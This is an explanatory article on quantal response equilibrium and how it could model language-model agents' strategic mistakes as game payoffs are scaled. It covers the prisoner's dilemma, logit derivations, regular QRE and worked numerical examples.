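# Quantal response equilibrium as a model of how language-model agents' strategic errors vary with the stakes

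## Games, mistakes and language-model agents

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a theory of games in which players make mistakes, but make them less often when the mistakes would lose them more payoff. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995, and economists have since used it mainly to describe how people play in laboratory experiments. A language-model agent, a newer kind of player, is a language model that receives the rules and payoffs of a game in text and returns a choice. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 such choices from six OpenAI models and fitted both QRE and a rival theory of their own to them.

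Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues argue in *FAIRGAME* (2025) that anyone who has language-model agents bargain, bid or set prices against one another needs to predict what the agents will do. A theory that assumes flawless play does not help predict their mistakes. With a good error model, a designer could measure an agent's mistakes in trials with small sums and forecast them for large ones. These include habitual mistakes, which Foster warns in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) an opponent could learn from one copy of a model and exploit in another.

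### A game and its equilibrium

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In a normal-form game, each player chooses once without seeing the others' choices, so each strategy is a single action and a table can show the whole game.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, to test whether people would reach the outcome the theory predicted. Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and each can betray the other (defect) or stay silent (cooperate).

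Buscemi and colleagues wrote a version for language-model agents that uses penalties, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reused it. Each cell below gives Row's penalty, then Column's.

| | Column defects | Column cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Row defects | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Row cooperates | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Penalties are negative payoffs, so the payoffs here are 0, −2, −6 and −10, and smaller penalties are better. If Column defects, Row's penalty is 6 for defecting and 10 for cooperating. If Column cooperates, Row's penalty is 0 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is the dominant action and cooperating is dominated. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Neither player has to predict the other's action to work this out.

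In most games a player does need one, and the guess usually takes the form of probabilities. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over a player's actions, such as "cooperate one time in four, otherwise defect". The expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by how likely each of the other player's actions is. Let Column cooperate with probability q. Row's expected penalty is then

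- 0 × q + 6 × (1 − q) = 6 − 6q from defecting,
- 2 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 8q from cooperating.

The payoff gap is the difference in expected payoff between two actions, given what the other player is expected to do. For Row's choice between defecting and cooperating, the gap is 4 − 2q. If Column chooses by tossing a fair coin, Row expects a penalty of 3 from defecting and 6 from cooperating, so the gap is 3.

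A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. Here the gap never falls below 2, whatever q is, so defecting is always Row's best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player is giving a best response to the rest. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both defect and each takes a penalty of 6. Both would prefer the outcome with 2 each, but from there either player could get down to 0 by defecting. (Some games, matching pennies among them, have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. The prisoner's dilemma is simpler in this respect.)

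A mistake is any action that is not a best response, and its size is the payoff gap between the two. In this game, cooperating is the mistake. It gives a player 2 more penalty points than defecting would if the other player is sure to cooperate, and 4 more if the other player is sure to defect. Nash equilibrium gives this mistake zero probability. A player who cooperates one time in twenty and a player who cooperates one time in three both contradict that prediction, and Nash equilibrium does not measure which is closer to it.

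All of this assumes that the player cares only about its own penalty. A player who wanted to minimize the two players' total penalty would cooperate on purpose, since cooperating lowers the total from 12 to 10 if the other player defects and from 10 to 4 if the other player cooperates. Cooperative choices can therefore be counted as mistakes only if we assume the player cares just about its own penalty, and that assumption is open to doubt for language models.

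### The same game in larger numbers

Multiplying every penalty by ten gives 0, 20, 60 and 100. Against a defector, Row gets 60 by defecting and 100 by cooperating; against a cooperator, Row gets 0 by defecting and 20 by cooperating. Defecting still brings the lower penalty in both cases. More generally, if every payoff is multiplied by a positive scale factor s, Row's expected penalties become s(6 − 6q) for defecting and s(10 − 8q) for cooperating. The gap between them becomes s(4 − 2q), which is positive whenever 4 − 2q is.

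Multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor doesn't change which of two expected payoffs is larger. The best responses, dominated actions and Nash equilibria therefore stay the same in any game, not only the prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues compare this scaling to a change of units.

They add that the result carries over to behaviour only if the agent is weighing nothing but the penalties in the table. A prompt usually also contains things that do not grow with s, such as a story or a description of the agent's character. Suppose an agent treats betrayal as if it added a fixed 5 points to its own penalty. At the original penalties the gap is at most 4, so the agent cooperates. When the table's penalties are multiplied by ten, the gap is at least 20, so it defects. Its behaviour reverses even though, judged by its own preferences, it made no mistake in either game.

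Scaling increases the number of penalty points a player incurs by making a mistake. Cooperating now adds 20 to 40 points, up from 2 to 4. This increase does not change the Nash equilibrium, but in QRE, how often players make a mistake depends on how many points it adds.

### How a language model takes part

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter writes one sentence for each cell of the payoff table, telling the model how much it and the other player get if they choose that pair of options, and then asks it to choose. A program reads the option's label from the model's reply and looks up the payoffs. If the game has several rounds, the program adds the result to the prompt and asks again.

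The labels are normally neutral letters, because words like "cooperate" would suggest which action to choose. A model may still favour a particular letter or whatever comes first in the list, so Foster writes each decision problem in twelve versions, which combine three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions and both orders of listing.

A single reply gives one action but not the probability of choosing it. To estimate a model's mixed strategy, the experimenter sends the same prompt many times and counts how often the model chooses each action. The replies can differ because the model draws its words at random, and each prompt starts a fresh conversation so that no reply can depend on an earlier one. Zhao and colleagues gathered 200 pairs of decisions for each pairing of models in each game. In the prompt, they gave the model the full payoff table and its role,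 and asked it to reply with one capital letter and no explanation.

Foster collected 480 replies per decision problem from models that ran on local hardware and 120 from commercial models, where every call costs money. For an action chosen about half the time, the margin of error is roughly 4.5 percentage points for the local models and 9 for the commercial ones. Samples of this size are enough to detect large departures from equilibrium but are much less useful for studying rare mistakes. An agent that errs once in a hundred replies will make about one error in 120, which is too few to tell whether its error rate halved when the payoffs went up.

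Experiments also differ in what they ask the model to achieve. Han and colleagues explicitly instruct their agents to minimise their total penalty, so a dominated choice in a single round would go against that instruction as well as the payoffs in the table. Foster describes the earnings in the prompt and lets the model decide what to do about them. A choice that lowers the model's own earnings is harder to call a mistake there, because the model might reasonably have been pursuing another goal.

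The number of rounds also matters. Zhao and colleagues and Foster both use one-shot games, in which the payoff gap in the table is the entire stake. In the experiment of Han and colleagues, two agents running on the same model play ten rounds and know the number in advance. According to the textbook argument, both players should still defect in every round. Nothing follows the tenth round, so they should defect in it. The ninth round then cannot influence the tenth, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first. Akata and colleagues accept this reasoning for their own ten-round games.

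But it relies on each player expecting the other to follow it. An opponent playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against this opponent, an agent that always defects collects 54 penalty points over ten rounds, while an agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects collects 18. Because cooperating early can be a sensible bet in a repeated game, repeated games are weaker evidence about mistakes than one-shot games.

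Finally, the experimenters state the payoffs but do not pay them. Foster's games list earnings in US dollars, but no money changes hands, and the penalties in the interrogation story are numbers that a program adds up. Economists who experiment on people usually do pay the stated amounts. Foster notes that when researchers raised the prizes in lottery experiments, people became more cautious only if the prizes were real. Foster leaves open whether a language model experiences such a game as hypothetical or real. Either way, raising the stakes changes only the text that the model receives.

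### What "higher stakes" can mean

An experimenter can raise the stakes in a game by widening the payoff gap between actions, multiplying every payoff by a larger factor, or adding a statement that the choice matters. People use "stakes" for all three, but in theory these changes have quite different effects, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

| Version of the game | Penalties | Cost of cooperating if the other cooperates | Cost of cooperating if the other defects |
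|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 2 | 4 |
| One-sided changes to the table ("harsh") | 0, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Scale factor of 10 | 0, 20, 60, 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Original, plus "this decision is very important" | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 2 | 4 |

In the harsh version, Buscemi and colleagues raised the penalty for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and the penalty for mutual defection from 6 to 8. Defecting remains dominant, but the payoff gap changes from 4 − 2q to 2 + 3q, where q is the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is therefore a larger mistake than before if the other player cooperates more than 40 per cent of the time, and a smaller one if they cooperate less often than that. Whether the harsh game has "higher stakes" depends on what the other player is likely to do, so the definition of the payoff gap has to include it. In games without a dominant action, changing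 only some of the payoffs can also move the equilibrium.

The scale factor, s, is cleaner because it multiplies every gap by the same number, whatever the other player does, and keeps the equilibrium fixed. Han and colleagues, who call this factor the stakes, ran their game at ten values of s from 0.01 to 1,000. The printed penalties therefore ranged from 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 to 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000. Foster varies the scale and the relative payoffs separately within one design. One player's prize for one outcome is 2, 4 or 8 times a base prize, and the base prize, to which all the others are tied, is $10, $100 or $1,000. This makes it possible to distinguish a response to relative payoffs from a response to their size.

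An experimenter can change a game's wording without changing its payoffs, for example by writing that the decision is very important or by moving the setting from a parlour game to a hospital. Akata and colleagues did something similar to check their results, expressing the same payoffs in points, dollars or coins and trying two cover stories. Because the payoff gaps stay the same, neither Nash equilibrium nor QRE gives a reason for the choices to change, unless the words alter what the agent is trying to achieve.

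Experimenters who pay human subjects can fairly easily separate the effect of the scale factor from the effect of the wording, because subjects receive the money however the instructions describe it. This is harder with a language model. "$1,000" in a prompt enters the expected payoffs, but it is also a phrase that appears in human writing where people are being careful. If the model plays differently after the payoffs are scaled, either the payoffs or the wording could be the cause.

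The question is whether language-model agents err less when more is at stake, and whether their errors decline as QRE predicts. In QRE, higher stakes mean a larger payoff gap between actions, and the most direct way to widen that gap without changing the Nash equilibrium is to raise the scale factor on all payoffs. An agent that erred less only when told that the decision was important would not support QRE. Neither would an agent that responded to the ratios between payoffs but ignored their size, because its error rate would be the same at $10 as at $1,000.

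## Quantal response equilibrium and how it is calculated

QRE comes from experiments on perception in which psychologists showed people two lights, or played them two sounds, and asked which was brighter or louder. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) recount in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, people seldom err when one signal is much stronger, but their answers approach random guessing as the difference approaches zero. QRE applies this pattern to games, with expected payoffs in place of brightness and loudness.

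Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a stimulus produces a sensation that varies at random from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two stimuli picks the one that produces the stronger sensation at the time. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability of a correct answer rises with the difference between the stimuli along the cumulative normal curve, a relationship statisticians call the probit model.

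Duncan Luce started in 1959 from the choice probabilities themselves. He assumed that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available. Each option then has a positive scale value, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its value's share of the total. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) describes how Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block brought both lines of work into economics in 1960, and where Luce's assumption fails. If people are indifferent on average between a pony and a bicycle, half of them should still take the pony when a second bicycle in another colour is offered. Luce's rule instead gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The same problem arises in a game whose payoff table lists one action twice under different labels.

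The simplest way to apply Luce's rule to games is to use expected payoffs as the scale values, so that a player facing payoffs of 3 and 1 takes the better action 75 per cent of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two drawbacks. The rule does not work with negative payoffs, as in the prisoner's dilemma with penalties. Its choice probabilities also change when every payoff rises by the same amount. Adding 10 to both payoffs cuts the 75 per cent to 54, although a constant bonus gives the player no reason to choose differently. The logit response avoids both drawbacks by using the exponential of λ times an action's expected payoff as its scale value, where λ is the precision.

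### Deriving the logit response

The exponential is more than a convenient repair. It follows from Thurstone's account if the random variation has a particular shape.

Suppose a player compares two actions with expected payoffs π₁ and π₂, but perceives them as π₁ + ε₁/λ and π₂ + ε₂/λ. The disturbances ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from the type I extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a draw falls below x is

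F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

The payoff gap is Δ = π₁ − π₂. The player chooses action 1 when that action's perceived payoff is higher, which happens when ε₂ < ε₁ + λΔ.

Hold ε₁ fixed at some value x for the moment. The probability that ε₂ is small enough is then F(x + λΔ), or exp(−e^(−x) · e^(−λΔ)). The density of ε₁ at x is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible x gives

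P₁ = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x) · (1 + e^(−λΔ))) dx.

The substitution t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−λΔ))) from zero to infinity, which is

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)).

Multiplying top and bottom by e^(λπ₁) produces the usual form, e^(λπ₁) / (e^(λπ₁) + e^(λπ₂)). With more than two actions the steps are the same and the denominator has one term for each action. (Extreme-value draws average about 0.58, not zero, but this raises every perceived payoff equally and so cancels out.)

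Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, states that in the two-action case the difference between two such extreme-value draws is logistic. McFadden also gives the converse, that among disturbances that are independent and identically distributed across actions, only the extreme-value kind leads to Luce's rule.

In the formula, λ and the payoff gap appear only as a product. At λ = 1, a player picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 point, 88 per cent when it is 2 and 99.3 per cent when it is 5. The standard deviation of the disturbance is about 1.28/λ payoff points, so λ is measured per point, and its value is hard to interpret without knowing what a point is worth.

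The disturbance has at least two interpretations. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe it as either a slip in calculating expected payoffs or a real influence on the player's preferences that the payoff table omits, such as a passing feeling of spite. Under the second interpretation, the player makes no mistake. The formula is the same either way, so a good fit does not establish that the deviations were errors.

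### From a noisy choice to an equilibrium

In the experiments with lights, the experimenter fixed the brightness, but in a game, the expected payoff of an action depends on the other player's choice probabilities, which depend in turn on the first player's. Robert Rosenthal worked on this problem in 1989, using choice probabilities that increase linearly with expected payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) gave the general solution in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point, meaning a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when each player works out expected payoffs from the others' probabilities and makes a quantal response to them.

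The prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 shows how it works, because both players are in the same position and there is only one unknown. Let c be the probability that each cooperates. Defecting is better by 4 − 2c points, so the logit response requires

c = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(4 − 2c))).

With λ = 0.5 and a starting guess of 50 per cent for c, the right-hand side is 18.2 per cent. Using that as the new value of c gives 14.0 per cent, and repeating the step gives 13.5 and then 13.4, where the value stops changing. In this QRE each player cooperates 13.4 per cent of the time, which is the error rate the equation gives for a player whose opponent also cooperates 13.4 per cent of the time.

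QRE therefore assumes that players respond noisily to accurate forecasts of how likely others are to choose each action, including by mistake. Such accuracy is a strong assumption for a first encounter between strangers, but it is easier to defend after many rounds with changing partners.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has a QRE. The quantal responses continuously map any set of choice probabilities to another, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a mapping leaves at least one set unchanged, which is a QRE. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one, and some games have several QRE at the same λ.

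At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so a player with n actions chooses each with probability 1/n. As λ grows, the probability of any action that remains clearly worse than another falls towards zero, and in the limit the players' choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit QRE approach only some of a game's Nash equilibria. In almost all games, the path that starts from random choice at λ = 0 leads to exactly one of them. The tutorial *Doing statistical game theory* computes QRE by following this path with Gambit, a software package for solving games.

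At moderate λ, a QRE can be far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues cite the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum, both receive the lower claim, and the lower claimant also takes a bonus from the other player. In the Nash equilibrium, both players make the lowest possible claim. For some bonus sizes, however, logit QRE puts almost all the probability on the highest claims. A little noise in one player's claims makes high claims more attractive to the other, whose higher claims then make high claims more attractive to the first.

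### Game A, solved at λ = 1

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, Game A has no dominant action. It is asymmetric and has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, like the games people played in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, 2000). Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
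| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects 9q from Up and 1 − q from Down, so the advantage of Up is 10q − 1. Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so the advantage of Left is 1 − 2p.

In Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent, since otherwise one of them would stop mixing. Row is indifferent when q = 0.1, and Column is indifferent when p = 0.5. Row's probability of playing Up therefore depends only on Column's payoffs. Row would still play Up half the time if the 9 were 2 or 900.

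The logit QRE solves two equations together:

- p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(10q − 1)))
- q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(1 − 2p)))

At λ = 1 we can solve the equations by alternating between them. If we start with p = 0.5, the second equation gives q = 0.5. The first then gives p = 0.982, the second q = 0.276, and the first p = 0.853. The values keep alternating between too high and too low, by less each time, until they settle at p = 0.894 and q = 0.313. To check the first equation, 10 × 0.3128 − 1 is 2.128, and 1/(1 + e^(−2.128)) is 0.894. For the second, 1 − 2 × 0.8936 is −0.787, and 1/(1 + e^(0.787)) is 0.313.

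At λ = 3 this procedure no longer settles, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. Goeree and colleagues (2018) recommend a spreadsheet for simple games: list many values of p, calculate the response that each one leads to, and look for the row in which the two agree. Solving Game A for several precisions gives these results:

| λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
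| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.795 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.100 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.100 |

As noise decreases, Column's probability falls steadily from one half to its Nash value. Row's probability starts at one half, rises to about 0.9, then returns to one half. Adding noise can therefore move Row's play away from 50–50, and a Row player at exactly one half could be choosing either at random or without error.

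Row plays Up more often than in the Nash equilibrium because Column's errors make Up the better action. If Row played Up half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, Column would be indifferent and, as a noisy player, would choose each action half the time. Against that mix, Up is worth 4.5 and Down only 0.5, so Row would move heavily towards Up. Column then does better with Right, but never by more than 1 point, and at λ = 1 a gap that small still allows frequent errors. Column therefore goes on playing Left 31 per cent of the time, and Up is Row's best response whenever that figure is above 10 per cent.

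The mistakes in this QRE are Row's Down and Column's Left. Down loses Row 2.13 points on average, and Row plays it 10.6 per cent of the time. Left loses Column 0.79 points on average, and Column plays it 31.3 per cent of the time.

### Trembles, proper equilibrium and noisy Nash

Game theorists had put mistakes into their models well before 1995, mostly for another purpose. Reinhard Selten wanted to rule out Nash equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. In his 1975 model, a player may "tremble" and pick any action with some small probability, and Selten keeps an equilibrium only if it is the limit of play as these probabilities shrink to zero. The probability of a mistake does not depend on how much payoff the player would lose, and in the simplest version all wrong actions are equally likely.

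Roger Myerson objected in 1978 that players would try harder to avoid worse mistakes. His proper equilibrium requires that if one action is worse than another, its probability be at most a small fraction ε of the other's, and it then lets ε go to zero. Worse mistakes are therefore rarer, as in QRE, but only the ranking of the actions matters. The same condition applies whether an action is worse by 0.01 points or by 100. Since both Selten and Myerson take the limit in which errors vanish, neither theory gives an error rate to compare with data. In QRE, errors keep a positive probability that depends on the payoff gap.

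The noisy Nash model supplies an error rate by assuming that a player follows the Nash equilibrium with a fixed probability and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. The probability of an error therefore doesn't depend on the payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey used errors of this kind in 1992 for the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game, and Harless and Camerer used them in 1994 to analyse individual choices under risk.

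Game A distinguishes noisy Nash from QRE well. Suppose each player follows the equilibrium 47 per cent of the time and otherwise picks either action with equal probability. Column then plays Left with probability 0.47 × 0.1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.31, just as in the QRE at λ = 1. Row plays Up with probability 0.47 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.5, which is one half, as it would be with any amount of noise. In the QRE, Row plays Up with probability 0.894 because Row responds to Column's errors, which never happens in the noisy Nash model.

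### Regular QRE

The logit formula is only one way of making better actions more likely. To find out which predictions depend on it, Goeree and colleagues (2005) set the formula aside and listed the properties that any sensible noisy response should have. A quantal response function is regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Interiority:** the player chooses every action with positive probability.
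- **Continuity:** the probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- **Responsiveness:** if the expected payoff of an action rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
- **Monotonicity:** the player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of such functions. Together, continuity and monotonicity imply that players choose equally good actions equally often.

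These axioms alone limit what can happen in Game A. If Column played Left less than 10 per cent of the time, Down would be Row's better action, so Row would play Up less than half the time. But then Left would be Column's better action, so Column would play it more than half the time, a contradiction. Similar reasoning excludes other combinations until only one rectangle remains, with the probability of Up between 0.5 and 1 and the probability of Left between 0.1 and 0.5. This rectangle covers a fifth of all possible pairs of probabilities. No choice of noise, logit or otherwise, can produce a regular QRE outside it.

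Goeree and colleagues also proved that, in a game closely related to Game A, if Row's payoff for Up against Left rises, Row plays Up more often and Column plays Left less often in every regular QRE. In Nash equilibrium, Row's probability of playing Up does not change.

The axioms also allow rules other than the logit. For positive payoffs, one is a power version of Luce's rule, in which an action's probability is proportional to its expected payoff raised to some power. This rule depends on the ratios of payoffs rather than their differences, so multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant leaves its probabilities unchanged but can change the logit's. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* adds axioms on how players and actions resemble one another, which narrows the predictions while keeping the logit as a special case.

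Experimenters usually pool the choices of many players. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, proved that if every player has a regular quantal response, the pooled response is also regular. But it need not be logit, even if every player's response is. Suppose half the players have λ = 0.2 and half have λ = 2. When the payoff gap is 1 point, together they choose the better action 71.5 per cent of the time, as a single player with λ = 0.92 would. When the gap is 5 points, they choose it 86.6 per cent of the time, as a single player with λ = 0.37 would. An analyst who assumed that all players had the same λ would conclude that precision falls as the gap widens, although no player's precision had changed.

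### Whether QRE can fit any behaviour

By the early 2000s, researchers had reported close fits between QRE and human play in auctions, bargaining and many other games. Haile and colleagues asked how strongly these fits supported QRE. The general definition of QRE requires the disturbances to have a mean of zero and to be independent across players, but not to have the same distribution for every action. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can therefore reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game, provided every action has positive probability.

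Their method is easy to apply to an absurd-looking pattern in Game A, in which Row plays Up only 10 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 90 per cent of the time. Against this opponent Up is worth 8.1 and Down 0.1, so playing Down, as Row does 90 per cent of the time, loses 8 points on average. Let the disturbance for Up always be zero, and let the disturbance for Down be +9 with probability 0.9 and −81 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 8.1 − 8.1 = 0, as the definition requires. Nine times in ten, Row perceives Down as worth 9.1, more than Up's 8.1, and chooses it.

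Column needs only a mild disturbance. Left is worth 0.9 and Right 0.1. If the disturbance for Right is +1 with probability 0.1 and −1/9 otherwise, its mean is also zero, and Column chooses Right exactly 10 per cent of the time. Both players are now responding to each other's actual probabilities, so the absurd pattern is a QRE. (The formal definition calls for continuous disturbances. Haile and colleagues show that narrow bell curves around these values do the job equally well.)

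Giving every action's disturbance the same distribution does not solve the problem if the draws can depend on each other. Goeree and colleagues (2005) illustrate this with two actions worth 1 and 2. The better action's disturbance is drawn uniformly between 0 and 20. The worse action's disturbance is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20. Both disturbances are then uniform over the same range, and subtracting 10 from each would give them a mean of zero. Yet in nine draws out of ten, the worse action's disturbance is 2 points higher, which outweighs the 1-point difference in payoff, so the player chooses the worse action.

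Goeree and colleagues replied that nobody uses QRE this way. In applied work the disturbances are independent and identically distributed across actions, as in the standard statistical models of individual choice. Either of two actions is therefore equally likely to receive the larger disturbance, so a player chooses each half the time when their payoffs are equal and the better one more than half the time when they are not. This excludes the absurd pattern in Game A without assuming the logit. A weaker condition is also sufficient, namely that swapping the disturbances between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

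A second treatment, in which the same game has different payoffs, tightens the restrictions. In the matching-pennies game that Goeree and colleagues analyse, each player wins or loses 1 point, except that Row wins X when Row plays Up and Column plays Left. If X is 9, the regular QRE fill a sixth of the possible pairs of probabilities, and Row plays Up at least half the time in all of them. If X is 0, they fill a twelfth, and Row plays Up at most half the time. The two regions share only the point where both players choose each action with probability one half. Any other behaviour that stayed the same in both versions would refute regular QRE, even if the noise distribution differed between them.

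The two sides agree on the mathematics. Haile and colleagues say that their theorem is no criticism of QRE itself, and they accept that the logit can be a severe restriction, especially in games with three or more actions. The two sides differ on how much confidence the extra assumptions deserve. Haile and colleagues think it plausible that disturbances grow with payoffs or are similar for similar actions, either of which would violate the standard assumptions. They also report that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each treatment, which restores some of the freedom that a second treatment is supposed to remove. Goeree and colleagues (2018), by contrast, say that researchers normally use one model across all treatments.

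The set of logit QRE also depends on whether the players share a λ. In Game A, the equilibria lie on the curve traced by the table of precisions if both players have the same λ, but fill the whole rectangle of regular QRE if each can have a different one. For example, no common λ produces an equilibrium in which Row plays Up 60 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 40 per cent of the time, but a λ of 0.14 for Row and 2.03 for Column fits these frequencies exactly.

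In a single prisoner's dilemma, QRE places almost no restrictions on behaviour. Goeree and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that it can match any cooperation rate below one half, and describe this as "some empirical content, but not much". In the version with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, QRE matches a cooperation rate of one in twenty with λ = 0.76 and a rate of one in three with λ = 0.21. The noisy Nash model can match the same rates. If players cooperate 13.4 per cent of the time, QRE fits perfectly with λ = 0.5, and so does noisy Nash if players follow the equilibrium 73 per cent of the time. Each model has one adjustable parameter to fit one observed rate, so a good fit is almost no evidence of how errors depend on the payoff they lose.

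An analyst can distinguish the two models with a second game, as long as the parameter values fitted to the first game are kept. In the harsh version of the dilemma, defecting is better by 2 + 3c points, where c is again the probability of cooperating. With λ still at 0.5, QRE predicts that cooperation rises from 13.4 to 21.1 per cent, because cooperating against an opponent who mostly defects now gives up fewer points. Noisy Nash predicts 13.4 per cent again. If cooperation did stay at 13.4 per cent, QRE with a fixed λ would be wrong, but an analyst who re-estimated λ for the harsh game would get 0.78 and again find a perfect fit.

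## What the theory predicts when every payoff is multiplied

Suppose an experimenter multiplies every payoff in a game by s, and the players' precision λ stays the same. A payoff gap of Δ becomes sΔ, so the logit response gives the better of two actions the probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−λsΔ)).

The formula contains λ and s only as a product, so multiplying the payoffs by four has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by four. The same is true in equilibrium, because this product appears in every player's equation. For example, a game with quadrupled payoffs has the same logit QRE at λ = 1 as the original game has at λ = 4.

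The odds of the better action against the worse one are e^(λsΔ), so doubling every payoff squares the odds, as long as the other player's behaviour stays the same. A player who errs one time in ten has odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the payoffs raises the odds to 81 to 1, an error rate of 1.2 per cent, and quadrupling the payoffs raises the odds to 6,561 to 1, an error rate of 0.015 per cent.

In the prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, QRE predicts that players with λ = 0.5 cooperate 13.4 per cent of the time. Dividing the penalties by ten raises the predicted rate to 46.2 per cent, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to about two in a billion. Almost the whole change from random to perfect play happens within a narrow range of scales. When the payoff gap between two actions does not depend on the opponent's play, the error rate falls from 45 per cent to 1 per cent as the payoffs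 grow 23-fold, whatever λ is. λ determines only the scale at which this fall happens.

### The units of precision

Since λ is measured in units of one over payoff, a precision of 1 per dollar is the same as 0.01 per US cent.

McKelvey and Palfrey had to deal with this when they fitted QRE to a matching-pennies experiment by Jack Ochs, in which Row could win 4 points or 1 and Column could win 1. *Doing statistical game theory* shows that they converted both players' points into 1982 US cents, at 0.2785 cents for a Row point and 1.1141 cents for a Column point. For the first 16 rounds, the best-fitting λ was 1.85 per US cent, which is 0.51 per point for Row and 2.06 per point for Column. Whether two players have the same precision can thus depend on the unit.

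For a language-model agent, it isn't obvious which unit matters. "$10" and "1,000 cents" are the same payoff, but if the model responds to the printed number, changing dollars to cents is like multiplying s by 100.

### Quadrupling one player's payoffs, or both

Two variants of Game A show what scaling does when neither player has a dominant action. Game B multiplies only Column's payoffs by four, and Game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had people play all three games. With p again the probability of Up and q the probability of Left, the logit equations for Game B at λ = 1 are

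- p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(10q − 1)))
- q = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(1 − 2p)))

and Game C has the factor of 4 in both exponents. The Nash equilibrium is the same in all three games, with Up at 0.5 and Left at 0.1. The QRE are not:

| λ = 1 | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 0.894 | 0.690 | 0.742 |
| Column plays Left | 0.313 | 0.180 | 0.126 |
| Points Row loses by playing Down | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
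| Points Column loses by playing Left | 0.79 | 1.52 | 1.93 |

Scaling has a direct effect on the player whose payoffs change and a further effect through the opponent. We can isolate the direct effect by quadrupling Column's payoffs in Game A while Row keeps playing Up 89.4 per cent of the time, as in the original QRE. Left then loses Column 3.15 points, up from 0.79, so Column would play it only 4.1 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the payoffs has the same direct effect as squaring Column's odds twice.

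Row would not keep playing Up as often, however. Up is Row's better action only if Column plays Left more than 10 per cent of the time, so as Column plays Left less, Row moves towards Down. That reduces Column's loss from playing Left, so Column returns to it to some extent. In equilibrium, Row plays Up 69.0 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 18.0 per cent of the time. Row's payoffs are the same in Games A and B, so Row's move from 89.4 to 69.0 per cent is due entirely to the change in Column's play.

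In Game C the feedback outweighs the direct effect on Row. If Column kept to its Game A probabilities, quadrupling Row's payoffs would raise the loss from playing Down to 8.51 points, and Row would make that mistake about once in 5,000 choices. In the QRE of Game C, Row plays Down 25.8 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as in Game A. Column's greater accuracy brings Row so close to indifference that the loss from playing Down is only 1.05 points, even though every payoff is four times as large.

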